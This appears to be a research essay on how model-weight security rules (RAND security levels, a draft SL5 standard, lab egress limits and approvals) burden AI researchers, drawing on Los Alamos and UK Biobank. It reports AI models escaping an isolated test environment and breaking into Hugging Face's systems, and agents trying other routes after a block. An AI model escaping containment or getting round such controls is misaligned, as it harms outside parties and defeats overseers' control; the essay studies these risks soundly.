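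RAND offered the levels as guidance rather than a standard, and thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Each level includes everything below it, so a researcher at SL5 would still have the screen that locks after a minute, though NIST's staff had complained about 15 minutes. RAND's lower levels also include password rules that NIST prohibited in 2025. SL1 typically requires a number and mixed capitals, and SL2 suggests a new password every several months. A laboratory that still followed those parts of the 2024 list would inconvenience its researchers for little benefit.

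Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) proposed a standard for the top level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI laboratories. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft, so it describes what researchers might have to do rather than what they do now.

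### Limits on how much data may leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. Model weights are much larger than most research results, so a low cap can make stealing them very slow without blocking ordinary work. Researchers don't have to do anything until they need to send out more data than the cap allows.

When Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, it said many were established practice elsewhere but that its egress limits were more specific to protecting weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits preliminary and says the company expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic did not publish the limit, how often legitimate work reached it, or how long it took to get an exception. Its next steps included "reducing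 exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls had exceptions, but it didn't say which.

Under one option RAND gives for SL3, researchers could run any code on the weights as long as the total output stayed below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND also suggests an example quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. At that rate, one researcher would need 2,000 months, or about 167 years, to send out a two-terabyte model.

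These two suggestions are hard to combine. One per cent of two terabytes is 20 gigabytes a year, or about 33 megabytes a month for each of the 50 researchers, which is a thirtieth of the suggested quota. Both figures are only illustrations, but a researcher who would rarely notice the larger quota might use up the smaller one in a morning. RAND also warned that people could use up a whole quota by accident, and thought laboratories might have to develop tools to prevent this.

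At SL4, hardware would enforce the cap, for example through cables with limited data capacity. At SL5, RAND would allow at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network by any route, and several people would have to approve each removal.

### Approval by a second person

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to prove her identity with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person to authorise the request. Access expires after a limited time, and then she has to ask again. Anthropic did not say how long access lasts or how quickly the second person usually responds, although the friction depends mostly on those two figures.

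Suppose a researcher named Ruth works with the weights four days a week for 48 weeks a year and waits ten minutes for each approval. If access lasts one day, she makes 192 requests and waits 32 hours a year. If it lasts a week, she makes 48 requests and waits eight hours. Each request also interrupts a colleague, whose time is not included in these totals.

RAND's SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each copy of a full set of weights. Few researchers would ever need this approval, because laboratories mainly make such copies to set up a new data centre or run another copy of a product. Other reviews would affect more people, since two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code and security staff would have to review sensitive actions before they ran. RAND says the review of sensitive actions could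 cause a significant delay.

At SL4, a change to the code through which people use the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice and block a malicious change. A laboratory can make most approvals faster without losing anything, but hiring more reviewers would not shorten this wait, and shortening it would reduce the protection.

Thiergart and colleagues would also require two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them a "custodian" with the highest of five levels of clearance. Ruth's wait would then depend on how many custodians the laboratory had and whether one was free.

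Researchers also have to keep confirming their identity. From SL2 upwards, RAND suggests using a hardware key for every sensitive interaction, or whenever about a minute has passed since the last confirmation. If Ruth returned to the weights 30 times in a day, she might have to use the key each time, whereas NIST's staff averaged 23 log-ins a day. Each confirmation would take only seconds, but judging by the NIST diaries, time may be a small part of the burden.

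### Isolated networks and removable media

Some proposals put the weights on a network with no outside connection. Another of RAND's options for SL3 keeps them on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. Researchers there could use the weights with any code and unlimited output. Ruth would have to go to the room and leave her phone outside, but she would face few restrictions once inside. RAND considers this option promising for the most flexible kinds of research, though more expensive and harder to extend to many people.

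Thiergart and colleagues would restrict work inside as well. They propose a large isolated network containing smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where the most sensitive weights could be used. Researchers could not try a few lines of code in an enclave, look at the result and try again. They would have to test all their code and have it cryptographically signed before it ran there. They could experiment more freely in the surrounding network, but without direct access to the weights.

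The draft does not estimate how long testing and signing would take. If each change took an hour to test and sign, a researcher who now changes an analysis 20 times in an afternoon could make only a few changes a day. She might avoid some of the waiting by writing a program with adjustable settings and getting it approved once. The draft is also meant for a different kind of laboratory, one approaching fully automated research, where AI models would write and run many of the experiments.

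Entering the protected rooms would also take effort, because two authorised people would have to be present at all times and anyone without the highest clearance would need a continuous escort. New data from outside would first go to a separate area for automated screening, and a person would review anything flagged, so a researcher who found a useful dataset might not be able to use it the same day.

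Both RAND and the task force would allow some use of removable media. RAND would keep memory sticks, phones and laptops away from the weights at SL4. At SL5, approved data could leave the isolated network on encrypted devices with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed to store the weights. Employees of the energy company complained that their encrypted memory sticks were too small, but here the small capacity would be deliberate. Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, make encrypted physical media the official route between enclaves for anything that exceeds the network limit. In both cases, a researcher could not use her own memory stick and would depend on the laboratory for an approved device.

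OpenAI reportedly moved in this direction in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a Financial Times article that drew on unnamed people close to the company and described stricter control of sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI kept proprietary technology on offline computers and required explicit approval for every outside network connection. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times article, so they don't confirm each other.

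### Who may have access

Another way to protect weights is to let fewer people use them. RAND's SL3 would allow up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to use them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Nobody would have permanent access, and those with access would undergo extensive screening every six months. A researcher outside these groups would have to use a more restricted tool or ask a colleague to run the experiment.

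RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better tools could ease the conflict, because researchers who can get their results through a restricted tool have less need for direct access.

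In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI after RAND's report, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though laboratories would probably keep them increasingly in data centres only. Even SL2 would be a noticeable change for researchers used to having the weights at hand.

Some restrictions also cover what researchers may know. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, reports from the same Financial Times article that OpenAI used "information tenting", which limited who could see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects in shared spaces. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to such know-how. A laboratory can put weights in one protected place, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an egress limit can't stop someone from passing it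 on in a short conversation. Protecting know-how is therefore likely to interfere more with how researchers work together than protecting weights does.

### Which research needs the weights to move

Most research can take place where the weights already are. RAND notes that people use weights often but seldom need to read them freely, and Thiergart and colleagues expect training, fine-tuning and interpretability research to run inside the enclaves. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. How much a transfer rule affects a task depends mainly on what has to come out:

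| Task | What the researcher does | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Sends the model questions and scores its answers | Usually only text and scores |
| Interpretability | Records and analyses the model's internal activity | Summaries, or very large recordings |
| Fine-tuning | Brings in data and adjusts the weights | Nothing, unless the new model must run elsewhere |
| Moving to another cluster of computers | Copies the model | The weights |
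| Outside testing | Lets another organisation examine the model | Text, or the weights if the testers run the model themselves |

An evaluation that produced 10,000 answers of 500 words each would generate about 30 megabytes of text, which would just fit within the smaller monthly quota worked out above. Interpretability research can generate far more data. Suppose a model has 100 layers and represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 10,000 numbers in every layer. At two bytes per number, recording all of them takes two megabytes per token, so 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words, would fill a quota of 1 gigabyte.

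Ruth would not normally need to take the whole recording out. She could analyse it where the weights are kept and send out a chart. Thiergart and colleagues recommend reducing results in this way before they cross the boundary. This works well when she knows what she is looking for. In exploratory work she may not know until she has looked at the data several ways, and a ban on interactive programming would slow that down.

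Her software might also be a problem. RAND points out that many existing ways of working, including popular debugging and interpretability tools, fail its SL3 requirements because they give users full access to the weights. Researchers would need replacements before they could comply. For some fine-tuning, RAND suggests a tool that would run inputs through the model, return the result, and work out how changes to the input would affect the result, all without showing the researcher the weights.

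Moving a model between clusters is harder to avoid. Under the draft standard, each enclave would occupy a single site and have no direct network connection to any other. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data frequently. The draft's speculative alternative is to carry model updates between sites on physical media once a day.

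Outside testers can often work through an interface that returns only the model's answers. If they need to look inside the model, the laboratory would probably have to run the analysis for them under SL4, because RAND would never allow third parties access to the weights or the protected systems that hold them at that level. Anthropic's 2025 rules let partners host its models if they had equivalent security controls, including approval for access. A small testing organisation might find it difficult to meet that condition.

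Researchers could avoid many of these demands by using smaller models. RAND's rules for research focus on large trained models, and Thiergart and colleagues would let lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. A researcher who can do more of her work on these smaller or lower-risk models therefore needs access to the protected weights less often.

### What the rules cost in research time

A rule that works in the background seems to place little burden on researchers. The closest published version of this claim comes from some of RAND's experts, who argued that output limits were very useful and would not significantly restrict legitimate work. Others said the limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. RAND does not report how many experts took each side or what research they had in mind. Both sides could be right, but about different people, since someone running evaluations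 might never reach a limit that someone studying the model's internal activity reached every day.

The experts also disagreed more as the levels rose. RAND writes that SL4 sacrifices much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. SL4 would give the security team what RAND calls "unreasonable" power to refuse requests from developers and even the company's leaders. At SL5, staff could not break a security rule even to repair a system that had stopped working. At these levels, the experts disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and the laboratory's culture.

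Anthropic said that its extra reviews and other controls on code changes improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", partly because its model Claude helped to review routine changes. It made no such claim about egress limits or second-person approval. It also published no measurements, and a company has an interest in describing its safeguards as practical.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains the clearest admission that tighter security slowed research. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly, monitoring its models more closely and "further controlling access to model weights". It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and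 some work was still resuming slowly in late August. But OpenAI had also paused some of its training, and it gave no separate figure for the controls on weights, so it is hard to tell how much those controls contributed.

Thiergart and colleagues say they want security that does not sacrifice the speed of research, and they invite evidence that could change their requirements. Evidence from the people who request approval would be useful. RAND's interviews included senior staff at AI companies, who may not be the people who most often wait for approval or run out of quota.

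## What should be expected of researchers under strict transfer rules?

The main studies of workarounds followed employees of an energy company, hospital staff and people working from home during the pandemic. None measured how AI researchers respond to rules on moving model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI described some of their rules without saying how often staff got round them. Any prediction about Ruth, the researcher who needs a colleague's approval to use the weights, is therefore an inference from people in other jobs. The prediction holds only if friction affects her as it affected them, and the evidence is too limited to give it a probability. A laboratory could still check such predictions against its own records if it decided beforehand what would count against them.

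### What other workplaces suggest

Ruth will probably mind a long wait more than a strict check. Strict approvals are often slow, but two people may need only ten minutes to examine a request that has spent two days in a queue. At the energy company, 38 of 118 interviewees had devised their own solutions because IT support or access was slow. In the same interviews, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse found 19 people who said they behaved securely because it took little effort or came with something they had to do anyway. One mentioned a new wing with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight, so the clear-desk rule needed no extra effort. The prediction would be wrong if a laboratory cut the wait from two days to ten minutes, kept the checks the same and still found just as many unofficial copies. It also doesn't help where the delay is itself the protection, as with RAND's 24-hour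 wait for code changes.

If the compliance budget is real, Ruth's patience with the transfer rule also depends on unrelated controls, such as a screen that locks after a minute. This is the least certain of the predictions, because no experiment has yet varied one security rule and counted violations of another. A laboratory could relax the screen locks for a random half of its researchers and see whether they became more willing than the rest to use the official transfer route. If they did not, that would be evidence against a shared budget, provided the test was large enough. Daniel's employer would have needed hundreds of people in each group. A laboratory that lets only 100 or so people use the weights would have to observe the same people over many weeks.

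Shortcuts should be most tempting just before a conference deadline or a model launch, when Ruth could lose the result by waiting two days. The remote workers in Posey and Shoss's diary study broke more rules on days when they felt more stress. A rise in shortcuts before launches would not confirm the compliance budget, though, because any delay does more harm when work is urgent. Researchers also transfer more files before a launch, so a laboratory should compare the share of transfers that were unapproved. If it found four unapproved copies among 100 transfers in a quiet month and 12 among 300 before a launch, the rate would be 4% both times, which would count against the prediction.

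The colleague who approves Ruth's requests has other work, and nearly all the requests are legitimate, so reading them carefully hardly ever changes the decision. The experiments on security warnings suggest that the approver's attention will fade with repetition. Tiredness may contribute little to this, since the Swedish nurses showed no sign of decision fatigue. To test the approvers, the security team could occasionally submit a request with a flaw in it, such as a destination that doesn't match the stated purpose. If approvers caught as many flaws after a hundred routine requests as after five, they would not be approving by habit. Faster approvals alone would be weak evidence of habit, since people also get quicker with experience.

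Ruth's manager has the same launch date as she does. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse report that line managers at the energy company went along with home-made security because, like their staff, they valued productivity more. A manager who lets one unofficial copy pass shows the rest of the team that such copies are acceptable. Teams whose managers are responsible for a launch should therefore have more unapproved copies than other teams, after adjusting for how many transfers each team needs.

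A good technical block may leave Ruth no shortcut. She would then avoid the burden in other ways, as the NIST staff did when they gave up their laptops and dropped projects. She might choose an experiment on a smaller model, ask for access that never expires, or take a job at a laboratory with looser rules. None of this would appear in a log of violations. Permanent access also tends to outlast the need for it. Nineteen people at the energy company worried about how it managed access, and one of them knew of five or six former colleagues who still had a working password. To check this prediction, a laboratory would have to record how many proposed projects need the full weights, how many permissions have no end date, and how many people leave. Security teams rarely count these. If none of them changed after the laboratory tightened its rules, or if they changed just as much in teams the rules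 did not cover, it would have little reason to think the rules were driving researchers away from the work.

### Ruth's twelve transfers

Suppose Ruth needs 12 transfers a month, mainly to move her fine-tuned models to another cluster for testing. The numbers in this example are invented. Each request takes her ten minutes to write, and two colleagues each spend five minutes checking it. Three of the 12 become necessary on the last working day before a deadline. A month has 20 working days of eight hours.

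With slow approval, each request takes a full working day, nearly all of it spent in a queue. With fast approval, someone is always on duty and the answer comes in 20 minutes. In a third design, the laboratory lets Ruth run most of her tests where the models already are, so only two of the 12 jobs need a transfer. Each transfer takes a full day to approve.

| | Slow approval | Fast approval | Most work needs no transfer |
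|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Time spent writing requests | 2 hours | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| Time spent waiting | 96 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Jobs a year that must miss a deadline or break the rule | 36 | 0 | 6 |
| Requests reaching the approvers each day from 30 such researchers | 18 | 18 | 3 |

The slow and fast approvals involve identical checks, so the laboratory gets no extra protection from the additional 92 hours of waiting. Ruth can do other things while she waits, so most of that time is not lost. The 36 conflicts with a deadline matter more, because a workaround would be tempting each time. We can't tell from the example how often she would use one.

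Fast approval also takes more time than the four hours in the table. Sasse and colleagues cite research suggesting that switching tasks can impair concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. If Ruth lost 20 minutes this way with each request, her four hours would become eight.

Ruth waits longer in the third design than with fast approval, but the laboratory makes far fewer copies of its models, and the approvers' work falls from 60 hours a month to 10. The approvers are also less likely to approve by habit when they get three requests a day instead of 18. The six remaining conflicts a year could still be dangerous, because they arise when Ruth is in a hurry and has little practice with the official route. Fast approval for the two remaining transfers would remove these conflicts and cut her waiting to 40 minutes a month.

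This combination looks best in the table partly because the table leaves out the tools. If running tests in place is slow, or Ruth's usual software doesn't work there, she has replaced one inconvenience with another. The laboratory would have to time the whole job, not just the approval.

### How researchers differ from office staff

Ruth should be more willing than most office workers to protect the file she is handling, because she better understands what a thief could do with it. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, since everyone interviewed at the energy company also knew that their information mattered. She may even use her expertise to justify an exception, deciding that an early version of a model is not worth stealing or that a machine only she uses is safe. She could be as wrong as the employees who thought that wiping a memory stick destroyed the data.

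Ruth also has a strong reason to comply because she belongs to a small group. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse point out that widespread non-compliance creates noise that hides signs of an attack. With only 50 or 100 people to watch, a security team can ask about every unusual copy, so Ruth has more reason than Daniel to expect that someone will notice if she makes one.

The threat of punishment is also more believable, because a laboratory can dismiss one researcher for moving weights, whereas a company cannot dismiss half its workforce for sharing passwords. This should make workarounds rarer, but it also gives anyone who has used one, or has simply made a mistake, a strong reason to keep quiet.

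Technical skill, however, makes it easier to get around the rules. When the mail system blocks Daniel's file, he has few other ways to send it, whereas Ruth can write a program that moves data by a route nobody thought to restrict. The whole team might use her program for months, and it might contain a weakness that she never notices. If the laboratory gave her the time, she could use the same skill to build an approved tool that returns results without exposing the weights.

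If a rival may publish or launch first, losing a day can seem to harm the company as well as Ruth, and she can break a rule sincerely believing that she is helping her employer. Someone whose late report will inconvenience only a colleague can't use that excuse as easily.

AI agents change the problem most. Researchers increasingly give them work such as running experiments, and agents don't tire of filling in forms. If an agent makes the requests, security fatigue should matter less for Ruth, and the transfer rule should take up less of her compliance budget. But the approvers may face far more requests. If agents multiplied each researcher's transfers by ten, the 18 requests a day in the slow and fast designs would become 180. At five minutes per request, each approver who had to read them all would need 15 hours a day.

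An agent may also respond to a block by trying another route. OpenAI's models did something more serious when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ruth may not know which route her agent took, so she may not have chosen a workaround in the ordinary sense. Her goodwill and her fear of dismissal would have little influence on what the agent did. As agents do more of the work, there is more reason to rely on technical limits rather than on researchers' restraint.

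### Los Alamos after 1999

Like Ruth, the nuclear weapons scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory know what their secrets are worth, have been through security vetting, and can be prosecuted for mishandling information. The laboratory went through two security crises within little more than a year. The first concerned Wen Ho Lee, a physicist accused of giving nuclear information to China. Then, in May 2000, staff noticed that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives held information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They turned up behind a photocopier six weeks later.

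Baker and Hamilton (2000), two former members of Congress, reviewed the case for the president in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. They did not establish how the drives had got there, so the loss may have been a mistake, a workaround or something worse. They learned more about life under the rules that followed the Lee case, which changed often, sometimes for a single unit and without consultation. Some employees could not run programs they needed if these took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because nobody could leave a classified computer running unattended.

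Baker and Hamilton described the effect on morale and productivity as "devastating". One employee said the safest way to work was "not to do any work at all". Another said the laboratory had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. That figure is one person's claim, but Baker and Hamilton also concluded that the laboratory had become less able to attract and keep talented people. This fits the prediction that researchers will avoid the work or leave. Other events may also have contributed, since FBI agents were questioning colleagues at the time, some staff had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers, and there had recently been a serious fire.

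The threat of punishment most clearly led staff to keep quiet about problems. The rules required them to report a missing drive within eight hours, but the director heard about it more than three weeks later. Some employees argued that the drives did not count as missing until they had checked whether another laboratory had them. One recalled that officials had earlier encouraged staff to report violations and then "started coming after us" when the number of reports rose. Baker and Hamilton recommended abolishing "zero tolerance" so that people could report problems without fear. If an AI laboratory punishes violations severely and then receives fewer reports, its staff may be following the rules more closely or hiding violations better.

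The energy secretary also set up the 19-member Commission on Science and Security under John Hamre, which visited laboratories across the department and reported in 2002. The commission found no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant. Scientists and security staff disagreed about which risks were serious and how to reduce them. The commission found that the department decided how much to spend on security without considering how much research was lost because of its security measures.

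In *Science and Security at Risk*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre wrote that scientists would protect secrets if the procedures were clear and they had a part in making the policy. He thought they were "like the rest of us" when rules were arbitrary and easy to get round. His judgement is based on interviews and visits, but he had a career in national security and no obvious reason to flatter scientists. He wanted the department to guard a few "islands" of sensitive work well instead of spreading its protection over everything. For an AI laboratory, that would mean strict rules on its most valuable weights and fewer demands elsewhere, an approach the compliance budget also supports.

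### The shutdown of 2004

In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing, and a laser there partially blinded a student. Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (2004) reports that the director, Peter Nanos, told a staff meeting that anyone who found security trivial or inconvenient should "seek employment elsewhere". He then suspended nearly all the laboratory's work.

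The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to work out what this had cost. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that 341 of the 384 activities were low-risk, and that these had mostly resumed by mid-August. The most hazardous ones, which included work with classified disks, mostly resumed between October and the following February. The laboratory put the cost at $121 million, while the agency that oversaw it gave an upper limit of $370 million. Nobody could calculate the true cost because the laboratory had not recorded how staff spent their time.

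Many weapons programmes postponed important milestones, but almost all had caught up by the end of the 2005 financial year, some by leaving scientists less time to analyse tests and correct designs. The lost work was large but mostly temporary, and a shutdown is far more disruptive than a transfer rule. Morale seems to have recovered more slowly. In October, when much of the work had resumed, scientists told Physics Today that morale was still poor, and many said that Nanos had overreacted and insulted them (*LANL resumes work, morale stays low*).

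*Los Alamos Workers Axed* (2004) reports that five employees lost their jobs after months of scandals over missing disks and unsafe practices. An investigation later concluded that the missing disks had never existed. In *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the Associated Press reports that the laboratory said it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not "falsified" an inventory sheet that showed the disks existed. Their reasons are unclear, but they had confirmed that the disks existed without finding them, at a laboratory where everyone knew that classified disks mattered. Approvers who sign by habit can be expected to fail in the same way.

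### What happened once the work resumed

Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and other removable media and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults. Even so, in 2006 an archivist working for a contractor took classified files home on paper and a memory stick. Her lawyer told The Vindicator that she had wanted to catch up on work and had shown the files to nobody (*Security has major flaws*). If so, she worked around the rules because she was behind with her work, two years after the shutdown. She pleaded guilty and received two years' probation (Swartz, *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced*). One case cannot show how common such behaviour was, and a defence lawyer has an incentive to offer an innocent motive.

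The investigation of the case found wider tolerance of security lapses. After the 1999 crisis, the energy secretary had ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified information onto unclassified devices. Seven years later, many of Los Alamos's more than 2,700 classified work areas still had computers with open ports through which anyone could do so. *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, by the department's inspector general, Friedman, also describes how staff in the archivist's work area gave every user access to a classified printer, whether or not their duties required it. They left equipment racks unlocked so that colleagues could restart computers. Officials let the contractor bring in unapproved scanners.

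These habits support the predictions about managers and standing exceptions. They also count against the assumption that high stakes, monitoring and punishment are enough to prevent shortcuts in a laboratory. Friedman did not compare Los Alamos with an ordinary office, so its staff may still have been more careful than most.

Los Alamos then changed how its scientists worked, as well as the rules. Douglas (2008), in *Classified Medialess Computing in the Applied Physics Division*, describes how a weapons-design division of 400 people was moving its classified computing onto central servers in locked racks. Scientists would have only a screen, a keyboard and a small terminal in their offices. They could move a session between desks with a smart card and leave programs running overnight, which would solve the bathroom-break problem. Douglas called such improvements "carrots" and hoped they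 would win users over.

This is close to the third design in Ruth's example. Most work no longer needed removable media, but some transfers remained, such as sending data to collaborators elsewhere or moving files between systems with different levels of classification. Douglas's slides set out what the division expected, so they do not show whether staff liked the system or broke fewer rules. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* (2004) notes that security experts had proposed a similar plan four years before the 2004 crisis, but nobody had carried it out.

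A later committee of the National Academies found that security at the weapons laboratories had improved enough that it no longer needed special attention. According to Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality*, the committee still saw a need to reduce the administrative burden and rebuild trust between the laboratories and the agency that oversaw them. Strict security and serious research could evidently coexist, but the resentment lasted for years.

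### Health data that researchers cannot take away

Medical researchers often work in secure enclaves, systems in which they can analyse sensitive data but not remove them. A Welsh enclave described in *Concealment and discovery* disables copy-and-paste and file copying, and releases only summary results after a review. The isolated networks proposed for model weights would work much the same way.

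*Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* describes a group of researchers in Scotland who had to visit a monitored room in Edinburgh to see their data, do all the analysis there and wait for staff to check the results. They had chosen this dataset partly because they expected it to be quicker to use than the alternative, but they used the room over a period of 442 days and ran into several problems that lengthened their projects. This is one team's experience, with administrative rather than medical records, but it shows how strict rules can cause delay when researchers have no easy way around them.

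A more serious case occurred at UK Biobank, which holds health data from half a million volunteers and requires researchers to use its own cloud platform. In April 2026 it discovered that someone had removed participants' data from the platform and offered them for sale on a consumer website. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) calls this a breach of its agreement with the researchers and their institutions. Nothing suggests that friction caused the breach, and selling data is not a workaround. Separately, some researchers have shared data by accident. UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, daily automated scans and penalties, and says it suspended a major US university because one researcher had been careless.

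After the data appeared for sale, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone. In its notice to users, *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, it acknowledged "serious consequences for researchers". In November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that the platform would reopen in stages, with stricter vetting of researchers, more active monitoring and tougher penalties (*闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026).

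The closure complicates the case against time-consuming rules, because a leak can take more of honest researchers' time than the rule that would have prevented it. Suppose the closure lasted 30 weeks and a researcher lost only one eight-hour working day a week. She would lose 240 hours, as much time as she would spend in five years on a rule that took four hours a month. Ruth might accept a slower transfer rule if she believed the alternative was a shutdown, but the rule would still have to prevent leaks.

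UK Biobank also chose a control similar to an egress limit. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that UK Biobank was introducing a strict limit on the size of files leaving the platform, so that researchers could export results but not much of the underlying data. It also planned to add an automated check on exports around the end of 2026. Most researchers will hardly notice the size limit if it is large enough for ordinary results, but if it is too small, UK Biobank should see a growing number of requests for exceptions.

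Tighter limits do not remove the need to monitor people after they gain access. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that reviewing researchers beforehand is not enough and that oversight should continue, in proportion to the risk, for as long as they use the data. This would give Ruth a reason to accept checks on her activity in exchange for making fewer requests in advance, provided the system could stop the weights from leaving in the meantime.

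The number of researchers who avoid enclaves altogether is harder to estimate, because people who never apply leave no record. Rho and Park (2023), in *An Investigation of Factors Influencing the Postponement of the Use of Distributed Research Networks*, surveyed 131 people in medical fields in South Korea about what made them hesitate to use networks that let researchers analyse data without receiving a copy. They noted that few earlier studies had considered such networks from the user's point of view.
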